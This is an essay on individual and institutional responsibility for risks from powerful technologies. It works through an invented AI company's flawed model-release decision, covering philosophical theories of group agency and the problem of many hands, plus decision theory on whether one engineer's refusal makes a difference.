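# Individual and institutional agency in managing risks from powerful technologies

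## What individual and institutional agency mean

Agency is the capacity to act on a view of how things are and a wish for how they should be. People have agency, and many philosophers and lawyers hold that some organisations do too. People commonly speak of organisations this way, as when they say that a company launched a product or a state signed a treaty. The relation between individual and institutional agency matters most when an organisation builds something dangerous. Making nuclear weapons, spacecraft, engineered organisms or advanced AI systems is too large a job for one person. Many people contribute, a few of them have the power to proceed or stop, and any harm may fall on outsiders who had no say. Moral philosophers, lawyers, economists and accident researchers all study who decides in such an organisation and who answers for the result, but they sometimes use the same words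 in different senses.

### A release decision

A company that trains general-purpose AI models plans to release a new one in March. One of its engineers has built a filter meant to stop the model from helping anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. An evaluator, whose job is to attack the model before outsiders can, tries 200 disguised requests and gets a useful answer to nine of them. She explains in a four-page report that all nine used the same trick, and that she had six days but would expect to find more with a month. Her manager tells the release committee in two lines, both true, that the filter holds in more than 95 per cent of attempts and that testing continues. The committee of five senior staff votes four to one to recommend release with extra monitoring. The chief executive reads the recommendation but not the evaluator's report, and approves the release. The board of directors can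 overrule her, but it next meets in April. A regulator receives notice of the release and can demand documents, but it has no power to forbid anything.

Nobody in this story lied, and nobody except perhaps the manager did anything a colleague would find odd. Suppose that in June someone outside the company discovers the trick, and people fall ill.

### Deciding and stopping

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision. The engineer may well have a password that would let him take the model offline on Thursday morning, but he lacks the decision right because no one in the company would regard that decision as his to make. The chief executive holds the decision right over the release, and the board holds the right to overrule her. The committee has a right only over its own advice. The manager has the right to choose what goes into the two lines. That right probably appears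 on no organisation chart, but his choice may have mattered as much as the committee's vote.

The economists Jensen and Meckling argue in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that the difficulty of passing on some kinds of knowledge encourages organisations to give decision rights to the people who already have it. The evaluator's hunch about what another month of testing would reveal is knowledge of this kind, and it was lost in the manager's summary. But people lower in an organisation have their own interests, so Jensen and Meckling argue that an organisation that gives them decision rights also needs a control system that motivates them to use those rights well. An evaluator with sole power over releases might block every one, because she would lose much more from a disaster than she would gain from a successful product.

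Stop authority is the recognised power to halt work without first getting permission. It is narrower than a decision right over the release, because its holder can block the release but not approve it, and someone else may later lift the halt. If the evaluator has to persuade her manager to ask the committee to recommend a delay, she has a channel for voice, which means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, but she does not have stop authority. A board that next meets in April also lacks stop authority in practice, unless a rule lets it convene before Thursday. In the invented company, only the chief executive can halt the release on her own, and she is also the person whose approval releases the model.

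### Looking ahead and looking back

"Responsibility" means different things when applied to the future and to the past. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* gives an everyday example of the first use, "It is your responsibility to analyse those blood samples", and contrasts it with the second, in which being responsible means being at fault.

Forward-looking responsibility is the task of seeing that something does or does not happen. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) adopts the political theorist Robert Goodin's description of what this involves. The responsible person satisfies herself that some process will bring about the outcome, checks from time to time that the process still works, and changes it if it does not. In the paper's example, the director of a public transport company must see to it that drivers have the right qualifications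 and that mechanics inspect the vehicles regularly. If she does this and a storm or a terrorist attack still kills passengers, she has fulfilled her responsibility, which requires only the ability to ensure safety in normal circumstances.

The chief executive of the AI company is in a similar position with regard to the filter. Much then depends on what counts as normal, and whether an attacker with a clever trick is more like a storm or a worn brake. The evaluator found the trick in under a week, which suggests a worn brake, though a defender of the company could reply that few attackers have her training.

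A forward-looking responsibility also differs from a duty in the strict sense. *The Food Warden*, a study of how people share out responsibilities for the safe design of a synthetic-biology product, follows Goodin here: a duty prescribes a defined action, and a responsibility prescribes an outcome. If the evaluator has a duty to test the model and file a report, she finished on the day she filed it. If she has a responsibility to see that no model with this fault goes out, she has hardly begun, and she ought to find out whether anyone on the committee has read past the summary. A job description can easily leave open which of the two she has. (In ordinary usage "duty" covers both, and the wider sense is the convenient one when the contrast is with knowledge or power.)

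Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or liability for something that has happened. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish three forms of it, and each demands a different degree of control:

- **Accountability** is an obligation to explain. A reasonable suspicion that the person had control is enough to create it. Someone who slaps a companion during a seizure owes an explanation, even though the explanation removes the blame. In June an inquiry may fairly ask the engineer to account for his filter on the same footing.
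- **Liability** is an obligation to put things right, for instance by paying compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether it presupposes blame or whether having caused the harm can be enough.
- **Blameworthiness** is being a proper target of blame. It requires some control over what happened.

Backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility are connected, because blame normally requires that someone did wrong, and one common way of doing wrong is to fail to meet a forward-looking responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* discusses a police siege in which a barrister died. One can ask what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bear for his death, and also what they owed to bystanders, relatives and fellow officers before anyone fired. The paper cites a legal theory on which courts assign responsibility for past harm partly to prevent future harm.

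### Knowledge, power, duty and blame

In a workshop with one owner, the same person may know of a danger, be able to act on it, have the duty to act, and be blamed afterwards, but nobody in the invented company fits all four descriptions.

| | Knows of the nine failures | Can stop the release | Duty before the release | Blame in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | By rumour | No | To build a sound filter | Likely, since he built it |
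| Evaluator | In full | No | To test and report | Little, if her report comes to light |
| Manager | In full | No | To inform the committee | Only if someone compares the report with the summary |
| Committee | From two lines | No, it advises | To give sound advice | Some, spread over five people |
| Chief executive | From the committee's advice | Yes | To see that the model is safe to release | Most |
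| Board | Not until April | On paper | To oversee the chief executive | Some |
| Regulator | Only if it asks for the documents | No | To protect the public | Some |

In this table, there is a wide gap between who has knowledge and who has power. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, describes the same gap in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He writes that people who knew of the defects in a badly designed organisation may have lacked the power to fix them, while those with the power may not have known, "though usually they should have known". That qualification matters because, as List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019), an agent is fit to bear responsibility only if it has the information needed to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it. The chief executive had such access, because she could have asked for the four pages. Thompson would not accept ignorance as an excuse if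 it was deliberate or negligent. He requires only that she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, not that she should have foreseen the particular trick.

A person can also be given a duty without the power to carry it out. A company might appoint a head of safety to prevent the release of dangerous models, but give him no means of delaying one. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar case, in which a government tells a diplomat to solve the Middle East conflict. They argue that others can assign a person such a task, but it becomes his moral responsibility only if he voluntarily accepts it.

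People also take on responsibilities that no one could fairly have given them. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no control over speed limits, and it would be unreasonable to require her to make the streets safe. She may take on the task anyway and then seek the control she lacks by organising her neighbours or running for the city council. The engineer who hears a rumour about his filter and begins to ask questions is in much the same position. Van de Poel and Sand think that taking responsibility in this way is usually admirable but not obligatory. It may become obligatory if the danger is serious or urgent, if the person is unusually able to deal with it, or if he already has some connection with the problem, and all three conditions could apply to the engineer.

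Blame is the least closely connected to the rest, partly because being blamed differs from deserving blame. The engineer could lose his job in June even though he followed the specification exactly, while the manager could keep his because nobody thought to compare the report with the summary.

### Group agents and many hands

So far the actors have been people with jobs, but the newspapers in June will write that the company released a dangerous model. That may be only shorthand for what those people did, or the company may itself be an agent. List defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on its environment in the light of both. This definition is undemanding, and he allows that even a thermostat can be read as meeting it. A moral agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and be guided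 by that judgement.

A group agent is an organised group whose judgements, and the actions it bases on them, cannot be reduced to any one member's. The invented company seems to fit. Its official judgement in March was that the filter was good enough, and it released the model on that basis. The evaluator thought this judgement too rosy, one committee member voted against it, and the chief executive had never examined the evidence behind it, but the company reached it through a procedure. List does not count the pedestrians whose uncoordinated movements cause a stampede as an agent, because a crowd has no such procedure. Nor is it enough for a group to be part of an organisation. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, points out that the left-handed employees of a company probably have no goals and perform no actions as a group. Philosophers dispute whether companies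 and states are "genuine agents" at all, as List and Pettit maintain in *Group agency*, and whether they can carry blame of their own.

The dispute would matter less if the individuals to blame were easy to find. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. The name probably goes back to Thompson's 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, which observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Van de Poel and two co-authors later defined the problem more strictly, as a case in which it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for the outcome but not reasonable to hold any of the individuals responsible for it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Responsibility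 and the Problem of Many Hands*). Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. For example, the engineer might be responsible for the weakness in the filter and the manager for the committee's ignorance of it. The problem also has a forward-looking version, which *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes as arising when a result requires collective action. In March, for example, somebody needed to check that the committee understood the evaluator's report, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

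### From the company to the country and to humanity

In this story, "the company must decide" plainly means that certain people with certain decision rights have to use them by Thursday. Now suppose the chief executive argues against a delay by telling the committee that the country must win.

A country, in the sense of a state, can be a group agent. Pettit (2023) counts states as group agents, and his five elements of group agency include an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment. A government with both could order the company to hurry or to wait. In the invented case it has done neither, so the chief executive is invoking an agent that has made no decision about this. The verb has also changed to "win", which means to finish ahead of a rival, and it is not obvious whether releasing this model on this Thursday, with this filter, would help anyone do that. Describing the development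 of a technology as a contest that one side must win is called race framing.

"Humanity must choose" assigns a decision to a group that has no procedure for forming a judgement and nobody with authority to speak or make commitments for it. Toni Erskine's *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001) argues that calls to action in international crises "lack specified agents" until someone allocates responsibilities, and so give no meaningful indication of how anyone might meet them. Naming an institution is not enough, on her account, because it must also be in a position to carry out the duty, and some states are sovereign in name only. Part of the difficulty may come from an ambiguity that *Collective responsibility for climate change* (2023) points out in the word "collective", which can describe either a problem or the entity that bears responsibility for it. A danger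 from AI or an engineered organism may be a collective problem even if no collective entity exists to bear responsibility for it.

It is still unclear how describing a choice as humanity's affects the people who hear it. The evaluator might press her concern harder because the stakes now sound enormous. She might also drop it because objecting now sounds disloyal, or because one person's report seems trivial by comparison.

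### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Different methods suit different questions. Philosophical argument can test whether it is consistent to blame the chief executive for not reading a report while excusing the board for not asking questions, but it can't establish how often executives leave reports unread. A formal model can be used to work out who should hold stop authority, given assumptions about how often each person is mistaken and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Its conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. In an experiment, a researcher can give the same worrying result to people who believe they are alone and to people who believe that four others have seen it, and then compare what they do. Because the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the belief affected their behavior. But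 the participants are usually strangers with little at stake, and unlike employees, they don't have a manager who will later review their work.

Accident investigators come closer to the real setting. With access to the files, they can establish who knew what and when, but they arrive after a disaster, with hindsight, and seldom study organisations where the same weaknesses did no harm. Researchers can study those organisations through surveys and interviews, estimating how many employees have kept a concern to themselves and recording the reasons they give, which may not be their real reasons. A case history can follow one scientist or officer through a decision in more detail than a questionnaire could capture. But historians tend to write about people who acted, especially those who proved right, so a collection of such cases cannot show how likely action is to succeed. Company rules,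 statutes and official speeches record who formally holds a decision right and how leaders describe what they are doing. The invented board's power to overrule would appear in such documents, but a reader would need a record of the board's conduct to learn whether it had ever used that power in time.

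## Philosophical arguments about responsibility in large organisations

In his 1980 paper on public officials, Thompson proposed judging each official separately, by what that person contributed to the outcome and with what knowledge and freedom. After an outbreak like the one in June, most people would instead blame either the chief executive, because she was in charge, or the company, because so many of its staff had a part in what happened. Thompson rejected both answers, arguing that they distort the notion of responsibility.

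### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

Blaming the person at the top can be unfair, because she may have had no way to prevent the outcome. It can also be too lenient. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes how a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, while the search for anyone else at fault often ends early. If the chief executive apologises on television, nobody may ever compare the manager's two lines with the evaluator's four pages. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, attributes part of the problem to moral philosophers, who tend to picture an official gathering information and carrying out decisions alone.

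Blaming everyone allows no degrees of guilt. Either all are equally guilty or all go free, so the committee member who voted against release is treated the same as the manager who shortened the report. Blaming the organisation itself does not help much either because, as Thompson points out, individual members still suffer the penalty and individual officials still have to make the reforms. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible, but not to fining companies, which he thinks the authorities can do without first settling whether a company is a moral agent.

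On his own account, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. "A cause" here means one contributing factor among many. The usual test is whether the outcome would have happened without the act, and in an organisation that test lets a great many people off, because one employee can often stand in for another. The engineer could say that if he had refused to build the filter, a colleague would have built it. Thompson replies that the colleague could offer the same excuse, and so could whoever stood behind the colleague, until nobody was responsible for anything. He therefore borrows a modified test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré: an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. (Whether a person should *decide* differently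 because someone else stands ready to do the work is a question for decision theory.)

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an investigator who asked which individual caused the environmental damage might have found no one, but would have been more likely to find someone by asking who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. In the invented company, the corresponding question is who left the committee unaware of the nine failures, which is easy to answer.

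Causation only determines who could be responsible. How much responsibility each person bears depends on what they knew and how far they were compelled. Thompson's standard for ignorance is whether the official should have expected mistakes of that kind, and he is about as strict on compulsion. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, did not choose his options either, but he still chooses between them. Regulators perhaps had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, Thompson writes, but they had the authority to insist on a matching increase in safety spending. A chief executive who cites a competitor's launch date as an excuse is in much the same position, and a critic can fairly ask what she might have done with one more week.

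Thompson admits that this accounting leaves a remainder. After an investigator has blamed each person as much as they deserve, the harm from a major oil spill or financial crisis still looks far larger than all their faults combined. The size of the harm is not enough to show that the group is also responsible, because the same mismatch appears when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at her phone for two seconds may hit nothing or may kill a family, and no one infers from the deaths that a second person must share the blame.

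### A release that most of the committee opposes

List and Pettit base their argument on how groups form judgements. Suppose the company has three people, Ruth, Omar and Lena, decide whether to release a model. A written rule says they release it if its capability is below the danger threshold (A) and its safeguards are adequate (B), and they settle each question by majority vote.

| | A: capability is below the threshold | B: safeguards are adequate | Own view on release |
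|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Omar | Yes | No | Do not release |
| Lena | No | Yes | Do not release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Do not release |

A majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, so the rule leads to release, even though two of the three members would have voted against release if asked directly. Philosophers call this mismatch the discursive dilemma.

If the committee followed the majority on every question, it would accept A, accept B and reject release, although its own rule makes A and B sufficient for release. It couldn't tolerate that inconsistency for long, because it has to give its reasons to a regulator and apply the same rule to the next model. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can admit every consistent set of opinions, give all members equal weight, treat all the questions alike, and still guarantee a complete and consistent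 set of answers. The usual remedy is to stop treating the questions alike, by having members vote only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from the results.

The drawback is that the group may now hold a conclusion that most of its members reject. In this sense, a group agent's judgement is not reducible to any one member's. The individual votes still determine the result, but nobody can work out the committee's position on release by counting its members' positions on release.

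A group that can form judgements must meet three further conditions to be a fit target for blame, according to Pettit's 2007 paper *Responsibility Incorporated*. It must face a choice with something morally important at stake, have the understanding and access to evidence it needs to judge the options, and have enough control to choose based on that judgement. The company plainly meets the first condition. It also had the evidence, in the evaluator's report, but the procedure kept most of it from the people who needed it.

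Control is more contentious, because whatever a company does, some person does. Pettit responds by comparing a company to boiling water in a closed flask. When the flask cracks, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, he thinks a company can control an outcome by arranging things so that some employee will bring it about, and that the employee who does so controls it too. The comparison seems fair for routine work but less convincing for a decision that depends on one unusual person.

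### Whether a group can be responsible when no member is

We can find individuals to blame for the vote above without appealing to the group. Ruth wanted the release and voted for it, so she is to blame in the ordinary way if she was careless about the evidence. Omar and Lena can't claim they were powerless, because both questions passed by two votes to one. Every "yes" was therefore pivotal, meaning that changing it would have changed the outcome. Omar could have stopped the release by answering "no" on capability, and Lena by answering "no" on safeguards.

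If a majority answers yes to each of two questions, at least one member must support the conclusion, as Ruth does, however large the committee is, because any two majorities of the same committee share at least one person. Pettit's argument therefore needs a third question. Suppose the rule also requires that monitoring would catch misuse quickly (C), and Ruth answers yes, yes, no; Omar yes, no, yes; and Lena no, yes, yes. Each question passes by two to one, so the committee releases the model even though all three members oppose releasing it.

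Pettit's own example has this structure. Three members of a committee in an employee-owned firm decide whether to impose a pay cut to finance workplace safety measures. Each rejects one of the three conditions for the cut, but the cut goes through. Every member can honestly say they opposed it, so Pettit concludes that only the firm is responsible. He also argues, on practical grounds, that excusing group agents would invite abuse. His real-life case, quoted in Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to penalise. The ferry case is weaker evidence than the vote, because Thompson could reply that the courts gave up on individuals too soon.

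Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions of Pettit's kind "too quick", and their later work gives the reasons. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

- She is an agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong.
- Her conduct made a causal contribution. They count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The act need not be necessary for the outcome itself.
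- She had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a contributor. The alternative need not have prevented the outcome.

All three committee members pass. Each cast two "yes" votes that helped carry a question, and each could have answered "no" to every question, which was the surest way to avoid contributing to a release. So all three are responsible, and the responsibility void disappears.

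But Omar would have to misreport his beliefs to vote "no" to everything, because he thinks that capability is below the threshold and that monitoring would work. Pettit's void appears only if such a vote is not a reasonable option. Braham and van Hees call it a normative void because a moral rule against strategic voting creates it, and they think strategic voting is often permissible. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, similarly argues that members who can vote strategically control what the group comes to believe and so are responsible for what it does.

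This seems right for political votes, but it is harder to accept for a safety committee, whose answers other people will use as findings of fact. If Omar denies that monitoring works, the monitoring team may spend the next month fixing a system that already works. And if all members vote strategically, they are in effect voting on release, and the company loses the separate judgements it wanted. But Omar has other choices that a voting model leaves out. He can answer truthfully and then tell the others that none of them wants this release, ask for a direct vote, or take the matter to the chief executive. If he sees the result coming and says nothing, his honest answers don't excuse him. If he learns of it only when the model is already public, Pettit's conclusion is much harder to reject.

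Braham and van Hees accept that voids can arise in other ways. Each member may have good but mistaken reasons to be certain what the others will do, and so see no way to lower their own contribution. Braham and van Hees consider this odd and unlikely in a committee, but they are less sure about other settings. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. Neither had a better strategy, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

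The committee vote's immunity to responsibility voids does not extend to all voting procedures. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) examines a broad class of procedures in which members vote on separate criteria and a fixed rule turns the results into a decision. It shows that some of these procedures permit voids even if members are allowed to vote untruthfully. A procedure is safe if, on each question, a "yes" can push the decision in only one direction. The release rule meets this condition because a "no" never makes release more likely. Under a more complicated rule, a member might have no answer that was clearly the safest, and then nobody could blame her for failing to give it.

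### Clean answers and concentrated power

Even when everyone in a group bears some responsibility for an outcome, they may be responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees imagine an economics department hiring one of three candidates. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The votes tie, and the chairman breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

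Suppose that a decision procedure always leaves someone responsible for each feature of the outcome, and that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features. Braham and van Hees prove that one person must then be able to force any outcome, whatever the others do. A company can get a single, uncontested answer to the question "who did this?" by giving the whole decision to one executive, but it loses the knowledge that others would have brought, and it concentrates power. Braham and van Hees would rather keep the committee and accept that its members will be responsible for different features of the outcome.

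That choice also has drawbacks. Each member can argue that her own share was the trivial one, and somebody has to weigh the shares against each other. A member may also be responsible for an outcome that conflicts with her values. On their account, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore, even though most of them disagreed deeply with Bush. Omar is likewise responsible for a release he opposed.

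The theorem is weaker in practice than it may sound. It shows that some possible pattern of votes will produce a void or a split, but not that this pattern is likely. It also allows almost any feature of the outcome to count, including features that would be irrelevant to any inquiry, although Braham and van Hees note that the proof does not depend on all of them.

### Those who wrote the procedure

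Somebody decided that Ruth, Omar and Lena would vote on questions but not on the release itself. If the rule had included a final vote, the model would not have been released. A natural view is that the rule's designer bears the responsibility that none of the three voters bears. Thompson argues more generally that officials who had the knowledge and authority to repair a defective structure, but did not, may be responsible even for very large harms that result.

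Blaming the designer of an organisation brings back the problem of many hands, because the design is often the product of many decisions over many years, and some of the people who made them have left. The designer may also have had good reasons. Voting on separate questions forces a committee to state its grounds, and a sensible designer might adopt the method without foreseeing a case in which every member is the only dissenter on one question, in which case she is no more to blame than Omar.

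Thompson's solution is to assign responsibility in advance. After a failure, the organisation should name particular people to oversee its structure and either change it or recommend changes, so that everyone will know whom to blame if it fails again. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation. Thompson concedes the irony that solving the problem of many hands this way requires involving more people.

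Thompson's proposal also needs a record of what individuals did. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. Its report cited, among other things, a "failure of imagination". Thompson remarks that presumably everyone should be more imaginative, but a reformer could not tell from this finding whose job to change. However, the proposal does little for the victims of a first disaster, who want to know who is accountable for the harm already done.

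### Taking part without making a difference

All these accounts base individual responsibility on causal contribution, however generously they measure it. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this requirement in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the absence of any one crew would have made almost no difference to the firestorm. If each airman is responsible only for the difference he made, then no airman is responsible for much, and nobody is responsible for the destruction of the city.

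Kutz holds that a person is accountable for what a group does together if he intentionally participates in it, whatever difference his own part makes. A person participates, in Kutz's sense, when he acts intending to do his share of a joint undertaking. An airman who navigates during an air raid participates because he reads the map as his part of the raid. Kutz does not conclude that all participants deserve equal punishment, because what each owes depends on his role and on who is asking. A survivor, for example, may reasonably expect some acknowledgement from a mechanic whom no court would convict.

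On this account, the engineer who says that a colleague would have built the filter anyway is still implicated, because he built it as his share of the project. The evaluator is a harder case. She reported the faults and expected more of them, so she hardly took part if the shared project was to release this model in March. She did take part if the project was to build and sell AI models, but then perhaps the canteen staff did too. Kutz's principle gives different answers depending on how the project is described, and the parties in June will disagree about the description. The case also differs from Dresden, because destruction was the purpose of that raid, while nobody at the company aimed at an outbreak. Holding its staff accountable as participants therefore requires a further principle, that people who pursue a goal together are also jointly accountable for the risks they take in pursuing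 it. That seems plausible when they knew about the risk, but less so when a manager had cut it from the summary.

### Responsibility gaps around AI

An AI model may cause harm that its makers could not reasonably have predicted, even when nobody inside or outside the company misuses it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap in such cases, which Da Silva defines as a mismatch between how much responsibility strong intuitions suggest there should be and how much the leading theories can assign to anyone. One of his examples, from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is a system that learns to diagnose lung cancer from biopsy images. Its makers have taken great care to ensure that it rarely misses a cancer, but much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause healthy people serious financial and emotional harm.

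Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), and at greater length in the full 2025 article of the same name, that the responsibility gap is an old problem. The gap supposedly opens because no human had the required control over what an AI system did. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, Llorca Albareda thinks we should understand it as we understand a company, through the idea of a responsible collective agent. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, we are left with many people who each contributed something, which is the problem of many hands. AI still adds new things to be responsible for, namely the enormous collections of data and the criteria used in training, and it adds scale, because there are so many systems in so many places.

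The reduction is attractive for the company in June, where an investigator would find that many people contributed. Da Silva's survey is not a reply to Llorca Albareda, but it gives reasons to doubt that the reduction always works. He argues that many hands and responsibility gaps may not coincide, and he notes that the classic voting cases need only three people. He also finds plausible a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which there is a gap only if a "merely minimal agent" does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human who had done the same would be. That definition does not require many people to be involved. A careful programmer might collect the data, train a system and run it alone, and the system might then do something harmful that she could not have foreseen. If there is a gap in this case, dividing the work among fewer people will not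 close it. Llorca Albareda could answer that nobody really works alone, because the programmer relies on other people's data and tools. But then almost everything people make involves many hands, so their involvement no longer explains what is puzzling about this case.

The other half of the reduction, which turns to collective agency, faces a difficulty that Storrs-Fox raises about groups with both human and AI members. He thinks such a group can understand moral matters through its human members, but is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action. For that, humans must play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. If AI agents tested the model, wrote the summary and approved the release, while humans worked only in other parts of the company, the company might not be culpable. Storrs-Fox therefore wants regulators and corporate leaders to pay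 attention to which roles humans have. He believes a mixed group with the right structure can be held to account for what its AI members do, and he would avoid letting AI agents act outside such groups as far as possible.

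## Decision theory on whether one person's choice makes a difference

As Thompson argues, an engineer who built a dangerous system may deserve blame even if a colleague would have built it in his place. But an engineer deciding whether to take such a job also needs to know whether turning it down would change anything.

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. The same argument would excuse almost anything, including working as a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job too. Few people would accept this excuse from a killer. But if people should choose by comparing consequences, it is hard to say what is wrong with the argument, because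 the consequences look the same whether or not the person takes the job.

A familiar reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did that. Glover rejects it, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's act has to mention the qualified rival waiting for the job. The question is then what would happen if every scientist with such a rival accepted the job, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Applying the test without considering what other people will do can lead to disaster. For example, a state in a balance of nuclear terror might disarm alone because it would be good if every state disarmed.

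"It makes no difference" can also mean two things. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, separates acts whose effect is tiny, such as one vote among millions, from acts that are "pre-empted" because someone else would do much the same thing instead. The weapons job is the second kind, and whether anyone does it may matter a great deal even if it matters little who does.

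### A small chance of a large effect

The usual reply about tiny effects is that a small chance of changing a large outcome can be worth a lot. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, applies this to an American presidential election, using an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result and a population of about 200 million. If the better candidate's victory would bring each American an average benefit *b*, and the burden of voting is *c*, the expected value of voting is 200 million × *b* ÷ 100 million − *c*, or 2*b* − *c*. Voting is therefore worthwhile if *b* is more than half of *c*. Parfit adds that a nuclear engineer might sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people.

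Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, generalises the argument with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one more chicken to suffer, whatever the size of the crate.

A customer's place in the queue doesn't affect whether they are pivotal. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them is pivotal, because the butcher would not have ordered the crate if any one of them had stayed away. But if 67 people buy one, nobody is pivotal. Even if the fiftieth customer, whose purchase completes the second crate, had stayed away, the next customer would have completed it.

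Kagan accepts that the argument can fail when a buyer knows enough about what others will do. If a customer somehow learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, she would know that her own purchase could do no harm, and Kagan thinks its consequences would then give her no reason to avoid it.

### A project with 100 engineers

Suppose a company assigns 100 engineers to a dangerous project, and the project slips by a year if at least 20 of them refuse to work on it. One of them, Priya, is deciding whether to refuse. Her choice makes a difference only if exactly 19 of the other 99 refuse. If each of them refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is C(99,19) × *p*^19 × (1 − *p*)^80, where C(99,19) is the number of ways to pick 19 people out of 99. Multiplying that chance by one year gives the expected delay from her refusal.

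| Chance that each colleague refuses | Average number of other refusals | Chance that Priya is pivotal | Expected delay from her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3 in 10 million | 11 seconds |
| 10% | 10 | 0.2% | 21 hours |
| 15% | 15 | 5% | 20 days |
| 20% | 20 | 10% | 36 days |
| 30% | 30 | 0.5% | 2 days |

Priya's choice rarely makes a difference in the bottom row, because the project will almost certainly slip without her, or in the top row, because it almost certainly won't slip at all.

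If Priya reasoned like Kagan's customer, she might divide the year's delay by the 20 refusals needed to cause it and credit herself with about 18 days. That is about right if each of her colleagues refuses with probability 15 per cent, but far too high if the probability is 5 per cent. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, makes this criticism of Kagan and others. He imagines a seller, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more next month only if he sells over 18,000. Budolfson argues that reasoning like Kagan's would imply that each purchase leads to roughly one more shirt. But Richard's sales have never come near the threshold, so the expected number of extra shirts per purchase is almost zero. The chance of being pivotal depends much more on how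 far the likely total is from the threshold than on the number of people.

Budolfson thinks that many real markets resemble Richard's basement. Wholesalers and shops always have some meat that goes out of date, and this slack absorbs the effect of one customer's choice. He also imagines farmers deliberately wasting more animals so that no single purchase could matter. This worse conduct would remove the consequence-based objection to buying from them. Priya's company could do something similar by keeping 30 spare engineers on the payroll.

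His objection is strongest when people have good information, as Richard does from years of sales figures. Priya may have heard only a few conversations in the canteen. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that each of her colleagues has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the figure is 15 per cent. Her expected delay rises from 11 seconds to nearly five hours, almost all of it from the unlikely case. That may still be too little to justify losing her job, but it shows how confident someone must be before she can treat her own choice as irrelevant.

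The figures in the table also hold only if nobody hears about Priya's decision. Suppose she announces it, and the announcement raises each colleague's chance of refusing from 5 to 15 per cent. The chance of a year's delay then rises from almost nothing to about 15 per cent, which is an expected delay of eight weeks. If the announcement raises each colleague's chance of refusing only to 10 per cent, the expected delay is a day and a half. Both delays are far longer than 11 seconds and come almost entirely from her influence on other people.

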